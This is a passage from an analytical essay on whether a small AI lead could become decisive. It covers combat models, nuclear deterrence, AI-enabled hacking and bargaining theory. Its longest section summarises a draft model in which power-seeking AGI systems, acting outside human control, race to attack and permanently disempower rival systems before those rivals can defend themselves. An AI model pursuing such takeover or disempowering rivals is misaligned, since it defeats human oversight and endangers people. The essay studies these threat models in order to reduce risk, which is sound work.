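In the difference form, k plays the same role as m in the ratio form. The choice between the two forms matters when both sides grow stronger. With k at 0.04, the difference form gives a side with a strength of 110 about a 60 percent chance of beating a side with 100. If AI makes both sides ten times as strong, the difference between them rises from 10 to 100, and the leader's chance of winning rises to 98 percent. In the ratio form, its chance wouldn't change, because the ratio is still 1.1. But each unit of strength may matter less in a bigger war, and if k falls to a tenth of its old value, the leader's chance in the difference form stays at 60 percent.

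Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit conflicts on an open, uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to fit conflicts with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. Under the difference form, even a side that commits nothing has some chance of success. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the theoretical derivations of contest functions into four types and find that all four can produce the ratio form. That is a good reason to use it, but choosing a formula does not determine the value of m.

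### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published equations in 1916 in which a small advantage matters even more. Hirshleifer treats them as the extreme case of the ratio form, with an infinite m, because the larger force (adjusted for fighting quality) always wins.

*A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) gives the version of Lanchester's model for aimed fire. Let R and G be the sizes of a red and a green army, and r and g the fighting ability of each red and each green soldier. Red loses soldiers at a rate of gG, and green loses them at a rate of rR. Every soldier can pick out a target, so an army's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it and how well they shoot. These rates imply that rR² − gG² stays constant during the battle, which is called the *square law*.

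Suppose red has 110 soldiers and green has 100, all equally good. The difference between the squares of these numbers is 2,100, so when green has nobody left, red still has the square root of 2,100, or about 46 soldiers, 42 percent of its original force. Red's advantage grows during the battle because each green soldier who falls stops shooting, which slows red's losses.

If both armies fire blindly into an area, an army's losses also depend on how many of its own soldiers are there to be hit. The square law then becomes a linear law, and red finishes with only 10 soldiers, or 9 percent of its force. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) links the linear law to the one-on-one duels of ancient warfare and the square law to modern forces that can aim or concentrate their fire.

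One army may also be able to aim while the other can't. Suppose two armies of 100 soldiers begin by inflicting losses at the same rate, but only red can see its targets. As red shrinks, green's blind fire hits less often, and red destroys green while keeping 50 of its own soldiers. If both could aim, the two armies would wipe each other out. A lead in sensors could therefore decide a battle between otherwise equal forces.

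Under the square law, numbers matter more than quality. An army with twice as many soldiers is a match for one whose soldiers are four times as good. If AI doubles the effectiveness of each of a leader's weapons, a rival with one and a half times as many weapons still wins with a third of its force left, because 1.5 squared is 2.25, which is more than 2.

These results are clear-cut because the equations leave so much out. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes their assumptions: the two forces are isolated, neither gets reinforcements, and nothing happens by chance. The equations also assume that everyone is within range from the start and that nobody retreats, hides or surrenders. In a real war, a losing army can withdraw after a tenth of its soldiers have fallen and fight again with new equipment.

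The law also fits historical battles poorly. It predicts that against 60 defenders of equal quality, 120 attackers would lose about 16 soldiers and 240 attackers only about 8. But *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* reports that in past land battles, attackers' losses rose with the number of attackers. Its simulations show the same pattern, because the attackers start out of range, so only some of them can fight at first, and a larger force gives the defenders more targets.

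### The Gulf War argument

Aschenbrenner's main historical example of a decisive military lead, in *Situational Awareness*, is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had at most about as many troops, tanks and guns, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a 20- to 30-year lead in technology, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

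He then argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which would make a lead of one to three years as decisive as the coalition's. Kokotajlo used the same kind of conversion when he compared fleets and fighter planes built 30 years apart. Aschenbrenner adds that a country can fall behind in one or two ordinary technologies and make up for it elsewhere, but one behind in superintelligence would fall behind in all of them.

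The war is good evidence that a huge advantage wins, but almost no evidence about whether a small one does. If each side had started with 3,000 tanks and the square law held, losses of 31 and 3,000 would mean that the coalition's tanks were about 49 times as effective as Iraq's. Aircraft destroyed many of the Iraqi tanks, so this figure describes the coalition's forces as a whole. With a ratio of 49, the leader's chance of winning is 98 percent even at a decisiveness of 1.

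Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a short lead in AI becoming a huge lead in weapons. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress. CAISI estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by eight months. Even if Chinese weapons lagged by as much, the gap would equal less than seven years of ordinary progress. Technology would have to advance 30 times as fast as usual for an eight-month lead to equal 20 years.

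Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar objection in *Against racing to AGI*. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that at some level, AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone at the level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it more plausible that very advanced AI would defeat today's AI but not AI that is only slightly less advanced. For a decisive advantage, a leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15.

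They also draw on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that a lead in AI would quickly turn into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on how many of the most important weapons, such as drones, a country has, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast AI could help anyone build them. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, notes that China accounted for 54 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. If manufacturing capacity determines military strength, a country slightly behind in AI could still field the stronger army.

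Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would solve robotics too, and that robot factories would give the leader millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. This may be right in the long run, but the argument then depends on how fast the leader can build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a large and sudden lead could produce new kinds of weapons or much better strategic decisions, but they consider it an open question whether anyone will get such a lead.

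AI could also raise decisiveness, so that smaller advantages win. Better sensors would turn blind fire into aimed fire and leave fewer places to hide. Faster planning would let the stronger side exploit an early success before reinforcements arrived, and machines that didn't panic or tire would remove some of the luck. But a weaker side can respond by spreading out, using decoys and buying large numbers of cheap weapons. Cheap drones in Ukraine have already made large, expensive platforms more vulnerable. The net effect could go either way. The Gulf War can't settle the question, because either a higher ratio or a higher m would have produced the same result.

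### Nuclear forces that survive a first strike

A country with far weaker armed forces can deter a stronger one if its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. A Lawfare article calls this ability to strike back the key consideration in nuclear strategy. It argues that the most important question about military AGI is whether it would break nuclear deterrence, for example by disabling another country's arsenal, and that who develops it first matters less.

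A technical edge that would win an ordinary war does not ensure domination of a nuclear-armed rival. Destroying 95 percent of a rival's forces would normally bring victory, but if those forces are nuclear, the remaining 5 percent could destroy the leader's cities. To prevent this, the attacker would have to find every weapon, destroy it or cut it off from its commanders before it was launched, and shoot down any that were launched anyway.

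An attacker trying to destroy all of a country's missile forces needs a very high chance of success against each target. Suppose the country has 12 missile submarines, the number of Columbia-class boats that the United States plans to build. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, it has a 54 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99 percent per submarine, its chance is 89 percent. If the country also has 100 mobile missile launchers, a 99 percent chance against each target gives only a 32 percent chance of destroying all 112. For a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 11,000 per target.

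But the attempts may not be independent. A new sensor could reveal every submarine at once, and one flaw in a command system could let the attacker disable every launcher. The attacker would still have to be confident that the method would work against the whole arsenal, and a realistic test might reveal it to the defender.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make such an attack possible. He suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers, that millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces from inside the country, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. As a recent example of successful missile defence, he cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which the defenders intercepted a reported 99 percent of 300 missiles. The remaining three could have destroyed three cities if they had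 carried nuclear warheads. More interceptors would help only if they didn't share a weakness, such as being unable to tell a warhead from a decoy.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI and based on interviews with senior national security officials and experts, looks more closely at submarines. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on submarines that are hard to find. Researchers are using AI to pick out the faint magnetic disturbance of a metal hull and to combine signals from different kinds of sensor. AI is also starting to look useful in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. Nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

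Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, putting it 50 years ahead of anything expected by the end of the new submarines' service life. They present this as an illustration rather than a prediction, and say the uncertainties are too large for quantitative estimates. They also quote experts who doubt that AI will speed up science much, partly because it could help researchers make good predictions from wrong theories.

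The same science would also help the defender hide. New coatings can make aircraft and ships harder to detect, and better batteries can keep unmanned craft at sea for longer. A government worried about its arsenal could build more launchers or decoys, which might be cheaper than the systems needed to find them.

A nuclear-armed state that fears a disarming strike could prepare to launch as soon as it detects an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that governments may move towards this hair-trigger alert if they merely believe a rival can find their nuclear weapons, so AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never made a disarming strike possible. They add that autonomous weapons might knock out command systems especially quickly, leaving leaders less time to work out what had happened.

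A surviving nuclear arsenal protects a country against conquest but little else. The leader could still outgrow that country, dominate its export markets or buy the loyalty of its allies, since a threat of nuclear retaliation over a trade dispute isn't credible. The result could be a large power gap without a unipolar outcome, at least until the leader found a way to neutralise the arsenal.

### Offence and defence in cyber conflict

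There is more direct evidence about hacking than about any other military use of AI, because researchers can test it outside a real conflict. But how much a model helps attackers also depends on defenders, who can use the same model to find and repair their own weaknesses.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) uses contest success functions to model how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more in ground invasions or in attacks through software flaws and the defences against them. In both cases, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. For example, a small army can't guard a long border, so even a small invading force can find a gap. If both armies grow enough, the defender can guard the whole border.

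Suppose a software program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
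| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

As AI improves on both sides, the attacker first becomes almost certain to succeed and then becomes likely to fail. A lead in AI also matters very little near the bottom of the table. If the attacker finds 99.9 percent of flaws and the defender finds 99 percent, the attacker's chance of success is still 63 percent, because it depends almost entirely on the flaws the defender misses.

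Several things could stop the defender from reaching that point. Programmers keep adding new flaws, and users install fixes late, which is how GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. The leader's AI might also find whole classes of flaw that the follower's AI can't recognise, so the defender would miss them however hard it searched.

AISI uses a simulated 32-step network attack to measure how far models can get by themselves. During 2026, models went from completing part of the attack to completing all of it, although Kimi K3 fell well short of the best American models.

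A small difference in ability can produce a large difference in success on attacks with many steps. A model that completes each step 95 percent of the time finishes a 32-step attack only 19 percent of the time, while one that completes each step 99 percent of the time finishes it 72 percent of the time. This effect shrinks as models become more reliable. If the follower reaches 99 percent per step and the leader reaches 99.9 percent, they finish the attack 72 and 97 percent of the time, and both are dangerous.

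A model's success against simulated networks is weak evidence about what states could do to each other. Designers of a simulated network make sure that an attack can succeed, while a well-protected military network may have no workable line of attack. A model can also retry a simulated attack. If it succeeds in 30 percent of independent attempts, ten attempts give it a 97 percent chance of at least one success. In a real conflict, the first failure might alert the defender, who could change passwords or disconnect machines. Even full control of a network may not create a power gap, because the victim may have backups, paper orders or forces that don't use the network.

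The simulation could also understate the danger, because a government could combine a model with spies, stolen passwords and experienced human hackers, and prepare for years before using what it had found. The results show that AI can carry out long attacks with little help, which makes them cheaper for everyone, but they don't settle whether a leader could disarm a rival whose defenders have models only a few months older.

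### How AI capability becomes national power

Better weapons are only one way for a country to turn AI into power. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes describes several ways the United States or China might gain or lose influence as AGI arrives. In his account, having AGI doesn't automatically make a country dominant, and the attempt to turn capability into power can fail.

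Pruet and colleagues write that AI could change relations between states by altering what force can achieve, which resources a country needs, and how well governments understand their rivals. The importance of a small lead depends on whether capability rises smoothly with computing power or jumps at certain thresholds. A follower loses little by being slightly behind if capability rises smoothly, but if it jumps, a small lead could be decisive, and the follower has more reason to act before the leader crosses the threshold. They also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas such as cyber security and ordinary elsewhere.

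So far, AI models' abilities have mostly improved together, and models that get better at mathematics also tend to get better at coding and writing. Pruet and colleagues infer that the group that reaches one threshold first may reach many first. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a country behind in AI couldn't make up for it with an advantage elsewhere.

They also give an example of how a small difference in planning ability could have a large effect. In many military operations, a move that looks good at first turns out badly several decisions later. Suppose the leader's AI can reliably look 12 decisions ahead and the follower's only 10. A trap that becomes visible at the eleventh decision would catch the follower every time. The lead wouldn't help with a trap that becomes visible at the eighth decision, which both sides would foresee, or at the fifteenth, which neither would. Real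 wars also contain surprises that no amount of calculation can predict, so this advantage would be largest in well-understood matters such as supply and transport.

For national power as a whole, Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its rival's AI computing power would make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace, but they have no answer yet. Past defence spending is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a large research advantage brings decisive power. In 2016 the United States spent $78.1 billion on defence research and development, more than seven times as much as all the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined. It still couldn't overrule Russia or China, which have nuclear weapons and are not OECD members. But humans did that research at human speed, and AI might get far more out of the same advantage.

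Counting chips can also mislead, because a government may be unable to use the chips in its country. Pruet and colleagues propose two other measures. *National Inference Compute* is the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. *Compute Mobilization Latency* is the time from a government's decision to use computing power for national purposes until that power is available. A country that needs six months to redirect its computing power could be weaker in a three-month war than a rival that has half as much but needs only two weeks.

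Several interviewees thought that adoption would matter more than the technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that can't absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece makes the same argument about the economy, that the advantage goes to whoever spreads AI through industry first. Its writer puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, well below most measured lags, but the argument doesn't depend on that figure. A country eight months behind in models could be ahead in practice if its factories and armed forces took a year less than its rival's to adopt each model.

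Military victory can also fail to produce obedience. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, considers weapons such as a fully disarming cyberattack or sensors that make the battlefield transparent. These would give their owner a significant advantage but would not remove the constraints on turning military strength into political results. The United States had an enormous technical advantage in Afghanistan for 20 years, and the Taliban still returned to power. One constraint there was the number of soldiers and police an occupier could afford to keep in the country. Aschenbrenner describes robot police that a dictator could use to control his own population. Similar robots might remove that constraint for an occupier abroad.

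## Whether the leader can strike before the follower can defend

A leader that could defeat its rival today may lose the chance if it waits. If its AI can disable the rival's military networks this month, the rival's own AI may find and repair the flaws that made this possible by next month. Contest success functions leave this out because they compare the two sides' strengths at a single date. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, presents a model in which timing decides the outcome.

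The actors in the model are AGI systems that seek power, plan strategically and pursue their own goals without human control. The first such system has reason to disable every potential rival, since a rival could later get in its way. Any later system has reason to expect this and protect itself. The outcome depends on four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is acting independently and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. This takeoff can end well before superintelligence, where Bostrom's ends.
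- *Lag* is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- *Attack time* is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers an undefended rival.
- *Defence time* is how long a system needs after takeoff to prepare a defence.

In the basic version, the leader always attacks and the follower always defends, each as soon as it can. An attack succeeds unless the follower's defence is ready.

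Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader's attack comes after takeoff time + attack time. The follower's defence is ready after lag + takeoff time + defence time. The outcome is therefore unipolar if

takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time.

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels, which leaves

attack time < lag + defence time.

The follower starts takeoff later than the leader and takes equally long, so it finishes later by the same amount of time, whether takeoff lasts a week or a decade.

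Suppose an attack takes 10 days and a defence takes 8. If the lag is 1 day, the follower's defence is ready on day 9 after the leader's takeoff ends, one day before the attack, and two powers remain. If the lag is 3 days, the defence would not be ready until day 11, and the leader wins on day 10. The critical lag is the attack time minus the defence time, which here is 2 days.

The follower is at a disadvantage even if defending is as quick as attacking, because it also has to make up the lag. CAISI estimates that Chinese systems are currently eight months behind American ones. If their takeoffs began that far apart, both would survive only if an attack took at least eight months longer than a defence.

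### Where the 92 percent comes from

Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack or the defence would last, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein first asked what follows from ranking the three times by length. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins even with no lag. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader wins before the follower has finished its takeoff. The leader therefore wins in four of the six possible rankings.

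| Order, longest time first | Outcome | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | One power | 70% |
| Lag, defence, attack | One power | 20% |
| Defence, attack, lag | One power | 1% |
| Defence, lag, attack | One power | 1% |
| Attack, lag, defence | Depends on the exact times | 4% |
| Attack, defence, lag | Depends on the exact times | 4% |

The first four probabilities add up to 92 percent, which is a lower bound on the chance of ending with one power because some of the remaining 8 percent may also end that way. Both cases in the 10-day example have the same order (attack, defence, lag) but end differently.

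The 92 percent figure is based on the beliefs of an imagined person, so it is not a forecast. This person is confident that the lag will be months, that attacks and defences will take days, and that a defence will take about half as long as an attack. The first two beliefs are almost enough to imply a unipolar outcome. But the model favours a unipolar outcome even without such beliefs. If each of the three times is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 days, independently of the others, the chance of a unipolar outcome is 83 percent.

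The calculation can also use full probability distributions for these times. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack time 6 days and the defence time 3 days, a unipolar outcome is almost certain. If the averages are 15, 30 and 3 days, the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 0.3 percent. Uncertainty also makes the sudden switch in the 10-day example more gradual. If attack and defence times each have a standard deviation of one day, the chance of a unipolar outcome is 24 percent with a lag of 1 day and 76 percent with a lag of 3 days.

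Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect defence to take longer than attack, because work on cyber security suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. This evidence is weak because AI systems may search for flaws so thoroughly that defenders gain the advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect defence to lag far behind attack if capabilities improve in unpredictable jumps, and only briefly if many projects have similar capabilities.

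### When attacking is worth the risk

A leader that doubts it will succeed may choose not to attack. In the next version of the model, each system picks the action with the highest expected utility. Let V be the value the leader places on attacking and winning, F the value of attacking and failing, and N the value of not attacking. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when

pV + (1 − p)F > N, or equivalently when p > (N − F) / (V − F).

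With N fixed at 60, the chance of success it needs varies widely.

| Value of winning (V) | Value of failing (F) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 60% |
| 100 | −100 | 80% |
| 70 | 0 | 86% |

If an attack fails, the leader might lose its trade with the follower or face retaliation. Without such consequences, the leader would attack whenever it saw any chance of winning. The follower's choice is easier. The burden of defending is small compared with being destroyed, so the follower defends even if it thinks its defence will probably come too late. The paper concludes that leaders will usually attack and followers will usually defend, unless failure carries a heavy penalty. Retaliation with nuclear weapons that survived the attack would be such a penalty.

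When defence is fast enough, letting both sides choose their strategies changes the result very little. Suppose a defence would be ready in time, and the leader has the values in the table's first row. The follower gets 60 if it skips defence and the leader doesn't attack, 59 if it defends, and 0 if the leader defeats it. The follower can't safely skip defence every time, but a leader that expects a defence won't attack, which gives the follower a reason to skip it. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone, the follower defends 80 percent of the time and the leader attacks about 1.7 percent of the time, so the leader wins only about once in 300 cases.

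### If the systems can choose roles or don't know who is ahead

The follower could also attack, and the leader could defend. The follower's attack comes after lag + takeoff time + attack time, so it beats the leader's defence only if lag + attack time is shorter than defence time. It also works only if the leader hasn't attacked first. The paper suggests this risk will usually deter the follower.

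They also think the leader will rarely choose to defend, because a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence. This fits poorly with their other argument, that a failed attack could bring sanctions or retaliation. If retaliation is severe, a leader unsure of success may prefer to defend. Overall, they find that a free choice of roles makes little difference.

Not knowing who is ahead matters more. A system that might be the follower has to consider that its rival may strike first, which makes attacking riskier and defending more attractive. The paper concludes that this uncertainty favours a multipolar outcome.

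The 10-day example suggests that uncertainty about who leads discourages attacks only if a follower would have time to defend. Suppose each system thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being ahead. With a lag of 1 day, a system that defends survives whether it is ahead or behind, but if both attack, each has a 50 percent chance of destruction. With a lag of 3 days, a follower can't defend in time. If its rival attacks, a system then has a 50 percent chance of destruction whether it attacks or defends, but attacking also gives it a 50 percent chance of total victory.

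### More than two systems

A leader with several rivals has to defeat all of them to become the only power. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of defeating each of five rivals, its chance of defeating all five is 59 percent. It also has to divide its resources among several attacks, which makes each one slower, and it faces more systems that might attack it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect a unipolar outcome to be less likely when there are more rivals.

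But the rivals may not succeed or fail independently. If they all need the same amount of time to defend and the leader can attack them all at once, a leader that can defeat the closest follower can also defeat the rest, because they started later. Extra rivals then help stop the leader only if one of them is closer to it than the previous runner-up was. They help more if their designs differ, because the leader then needs a separate plan for each.

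### What the authors recommend

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want to make multipolar outcomes more likely because they think humans would tend to be safer in them. Each version of the model suggests ways to do this.

| Intervention | Intended effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Find and repair flaws before a system is released | Shortens defence time | Protects only against attacks that developers can foresee |
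| Have more AGI projects | Shortens the lag | Makes it harder to agree not to build AGI, or to detect dangerous systems |
| Limit access to resources | Lengthens attack time more than defence time | May lengthen the lag too |
| Give systems less information about rivals | Makes the leader less sure of success | Can make bargaining harder |
| Give systems limited goals, or make them care less about the far future | Makes total victory less valuable | Developers have to succeed in shaping the systems' goals |
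| Raise the cost of a failed attack, for example through trade | Deters the leader | Works only if the attack might fail |
| Keep systems unsure who is ahead | Makes defending more attractive | Does little if followers can't defend in time |
| Make systems more varied | Makes it slower to attack them all | One method of alignment may not work for all of them |

The authors doubt that having more projects or more varied systems would improve safety overall. They are more confident about the other measures, and think it may be easier to change what AI systems believe and value than to change attack time, defence time or lag directly. A reader objected that a developer careless enough to build a dangerous AI might also fail to adopt the safeguards.

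The case for limiting resources depends on the follower's lag staying the same. In the paper's example, attack takes 100, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the follower is ready at 101, just too late. If scarcity lengthens attack to 150 and defence to 75, the follower is ready at 126, in time to defend itself. But scarcity could also slow the follower's development. If the lag also grew by half, the follower would be ready at 151.5, again just too late. And if defence takes longer than attack, slowing both by the same percentage only helps the leader.

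### How takeoff speed can matter after all

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom's argument that a takeoff that speeds up near its end favours the leader. In their model, the shape of takeoff makes no difference because an attack's success doesn't depend on the two sides' relative capability. They admit that the shape would matter if a stronger attacker had a better chance against the same defence.

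The critical lag (the attack time minus the defence time) also changes if a system keeps getting faster after its takeoff ends. Suppose an attack would take 10 days and a defence 8 at the system's initial speed, but that speed doubles every 4 days. The attack then takes 5.8 days and the defence 5.0. The critical lag falls from 2 days to 0.8, so a follower that is 1 day behind is no longer safe. Acceleration therefore helps the leader unless the follower's lag shrinks too. Steps that depend on factories or people may not speed up as much, however.

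Takeoff time also no longer cancels out if the two systems' takeoffs differ in length. The paper mentions that making an AI safe might slow it down. Suppose takeoff lasts 30 days for the leader and 28 for a less careful follower that starts 3 days later. The follower then finishes only 1 day behind the leader and can defend in time. With a takeoff of 300 days, a difference of 1 percent is 3 days, enough to reverse the result in either direction. In a slow takeoff, it would therefore be hard to predict from the initial lag who could attack in time.

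### Early defences and partial attacks

Defenders can do much of their work before the race begins. If a follower's developers have already done 5 of the 8 days' work, its defence time falls to 3 days, and it can be up to 7 days behind the leader and still defend in time. But if the leader's developers have also done 5 days' work on the attack, the attack time falls to 5 days and the critical lag returns to 2 days.

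A nuclear-armed state has already built much of its defence, so a leader would have to develop a way to disarm it before it could respond. Finding and destroying every submarine might require years of building sensors and weapons. If an attack took three years to prepare and the follower needed one more year to protect its arsenal, the follower could survive a lag of almost two years. If the leader instead found a flaw in the arsenal's command system that it could exploit within a week, a lag of a month would be too long. If AI systems remain under human control, officials might also take weeks or months to authorise an attack, which would add to the attack time.

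A real attack might only partly succeed. It might destroy most of a follower's computers while copies of the follower's AI survive elsewhere, and the follower could then rebuild or retaliate. The model has only one round, so it can't show which side would benefit from a second. A damaged follower would be further behind, but it would know that the leader was hostile.

The follower might also notice the attack before it is complete. If each of 32 steps has a 2 percent chance of alerting the follower, the chance that it notices at some point is 48 percent. An early warning could let it disconnect its systems, but one at the last step might come too late.

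A reader of the draft expected more realistic models to favour the leader, because the leader could use its information and resources in ways that a simple choice between attacking and defending leaves out. For example, it could lengthen the lag by buying up chips that the follower needs.

These questions remain open partly because the model has been developed little since. The paper was presented as a draft for feedback. The Center for AI Safety's profile page *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists it without a journal but marks another paper by the same pair as published. Goldstein's later published work on conflict uses a bargaining model instead.

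### Whether AI systems would bargain instead

Wars destroy resources, so both sides could do better by agreeing to the division they would expect from a war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) takes this argument from the political scientist James Fearon and applies it to humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power, but the calculation works for any two sides. Suppose each side has a 50 percent chance of winning everything and a war would destroy 20 percent of it. War is then worth 40 percent of the original total to each side, so both prefer any deal that gives each more than 40 percent.

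A bargain is possible even if the leader is certain to win. Suppose its attack would destroy 5 percent of what the two sides are fighting over. War would leave the leader with 95 percent and the follower with nothing, so both would gain from a deal that gave the follower 3 percent and the leader the rest. But the less an attack would destroy, the smaller the share the follower can get. For this reason, Goldstein's analysis in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* excludes AI systems dramatically stronger than humans, and he compares such a conflict to people stepping on anthills. A commenter on the paper made a similar point, that working out how ants could negotiate with humans would solve only a small part of the ants' problem.

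Bargaining can also fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and one side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning while the other thinks its own chance is 60 percent. The first then expects to get 56 percent of the original total from war, on average, and the second expects 48 percent. These add up to 104 percent, so no division gives both sides as much as they expect from fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend hiding information from AI systems. They acknowledge that this could cause wars if the systems can bargain, but their recommendation depends on the assumption that such systems couldn't keep a bargain.

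They assume this because neither side could trust the other. The leader could accept the follower's concessions and attack anyway, and concessions might make its next attack easier. The follower could also break its promises once its defence is ready. In the 10-day example with a lag of 3 days, the leader can win on day 10, but if it accepts a deal and waits, the follower's defence is ready by day 11.

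Goldstein also expects humans and AI systems to misjudge each other because they analyse information differently, and to lack shared limits on war, such as sparing cities. Two AI systems built by similar methods might understand each other better, but shifts in power would still be a problem because both would be improving quickly.

AI systems might be able to make promises that humans can't. One system could let another inspect a copy of its program to see what it would do, although the inspector would have to know that the copy was genuine. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton) extends earlier work on agents that can read each other's programs to cases where the agents also have private information. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* accepts that credible promises and disclosure could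 prevent some conflicts, but warns that competition early in a takeoff may make these methods too risky to adopt.

Even perfectly credible commitments can lead to conflict. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AI systems, Alice and Bob, that first commit to rules for bargaining and then negotiate. The rules can be conditional. For example, Alice might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. But if Alice has committed to demanding 50 percent and Bob has committed to demanding 70 percent, their demands are incompatible and they may fight. Each has a reason to commit early, hoping the other will adapt, and each may refuse to look at the other's commitments to avoid pressure to adapt. The model assumes that only two systems interact and that neither has private information, so real negotiations could go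 wrong in more ways.

Systems that expect such clashes could agree on how to make them less destructive. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a 2024 result giving conditions under which each agent would choose a method that leaves it no worse off than fully conceding to the other's demand would. If Alice demands 50 percent and Bob demands 70, Alice would get at least 30 and Bob at least 50, even though they failed to agree. The agenda treats the assumptions behind this result as an open problem.

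Timing limits all of these methods, because the leader can't bargain with a follower that doesn't exist yet. Under the paper's illustrative probabilities, there is a 91 percent chance that the lag is longer than the attack time. In that case, the leader could attack before the follower's takeoff ended and, if takeoff was short, before it began. If the follower didn't exist yet, the leader would have to negotiate with its developers or hold back without a deal.

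Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein thought that bargaining, if it worked, would tend to favour a multipolar outcome. A reader pointed out that AI systems able to make unbreakable agreements could instead act as one, pursuing a compromise between their goals that reflected their relative power. If none could later leave the agreement and defend itself, the outcome would be unipolar without an attack.

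## What rivals do before a lead becomes decisive

A state that expects to become powerless against a rival can act before that happens. It can look for allies, sabotage the rival's AI project, attack, speed up its own research, or propose limits for both sides. Its choice depends largely on whether it believes the rival's promises about how the rival will behave once it is stronger.

### Why a promise may not prevent a war

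*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows how two states can fail to reach the kind of bargain Goldstein describes, even if they agree about who would win and understand each other's aims perfectly. In a *commitment problem*, both sides would prefer a deal to a war, but one side will later have the power and a reason to break the deal, and nobody can make that side keep it.

Suppose a leader and a follower dispute something worth 100. If they fight now, the follower has a 40 percent chance of winning all of it and loses 15 in the war either way, so fighting is worth 40 − 15 = 25 to it. By next year, improvements in the leader's AI will have cut the follower's chance to 10 percent. Fighting would then be worth 10 − 15 = −5, which is worse than giving in, so the leader could demand everything and get it. The follower therefore does better by fighting now.

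The leader doesn't want this war either. If the leader would also lose 15 by fighting, it expects 60 − 15 = 45 from a war now, and the two sides would both do better with a permanent split of 70 for the leader and 30 for the follower. But the follower knows that the leader could reopen the deal next year without risking a fight.

In Fearon's full model, the two sides divide the benefits again in every period, so the leader can try to prevent war by giving the follower all of the first period's benefits. If one year's benefits are worth 10 of the 100, the follower gets 10, which is still less than 25. If the leader needed only three months to become dominant, it would have less than 3 to give before the balance shifted. Fast AI progress therefore makes such a war harder to prevent with concessions.

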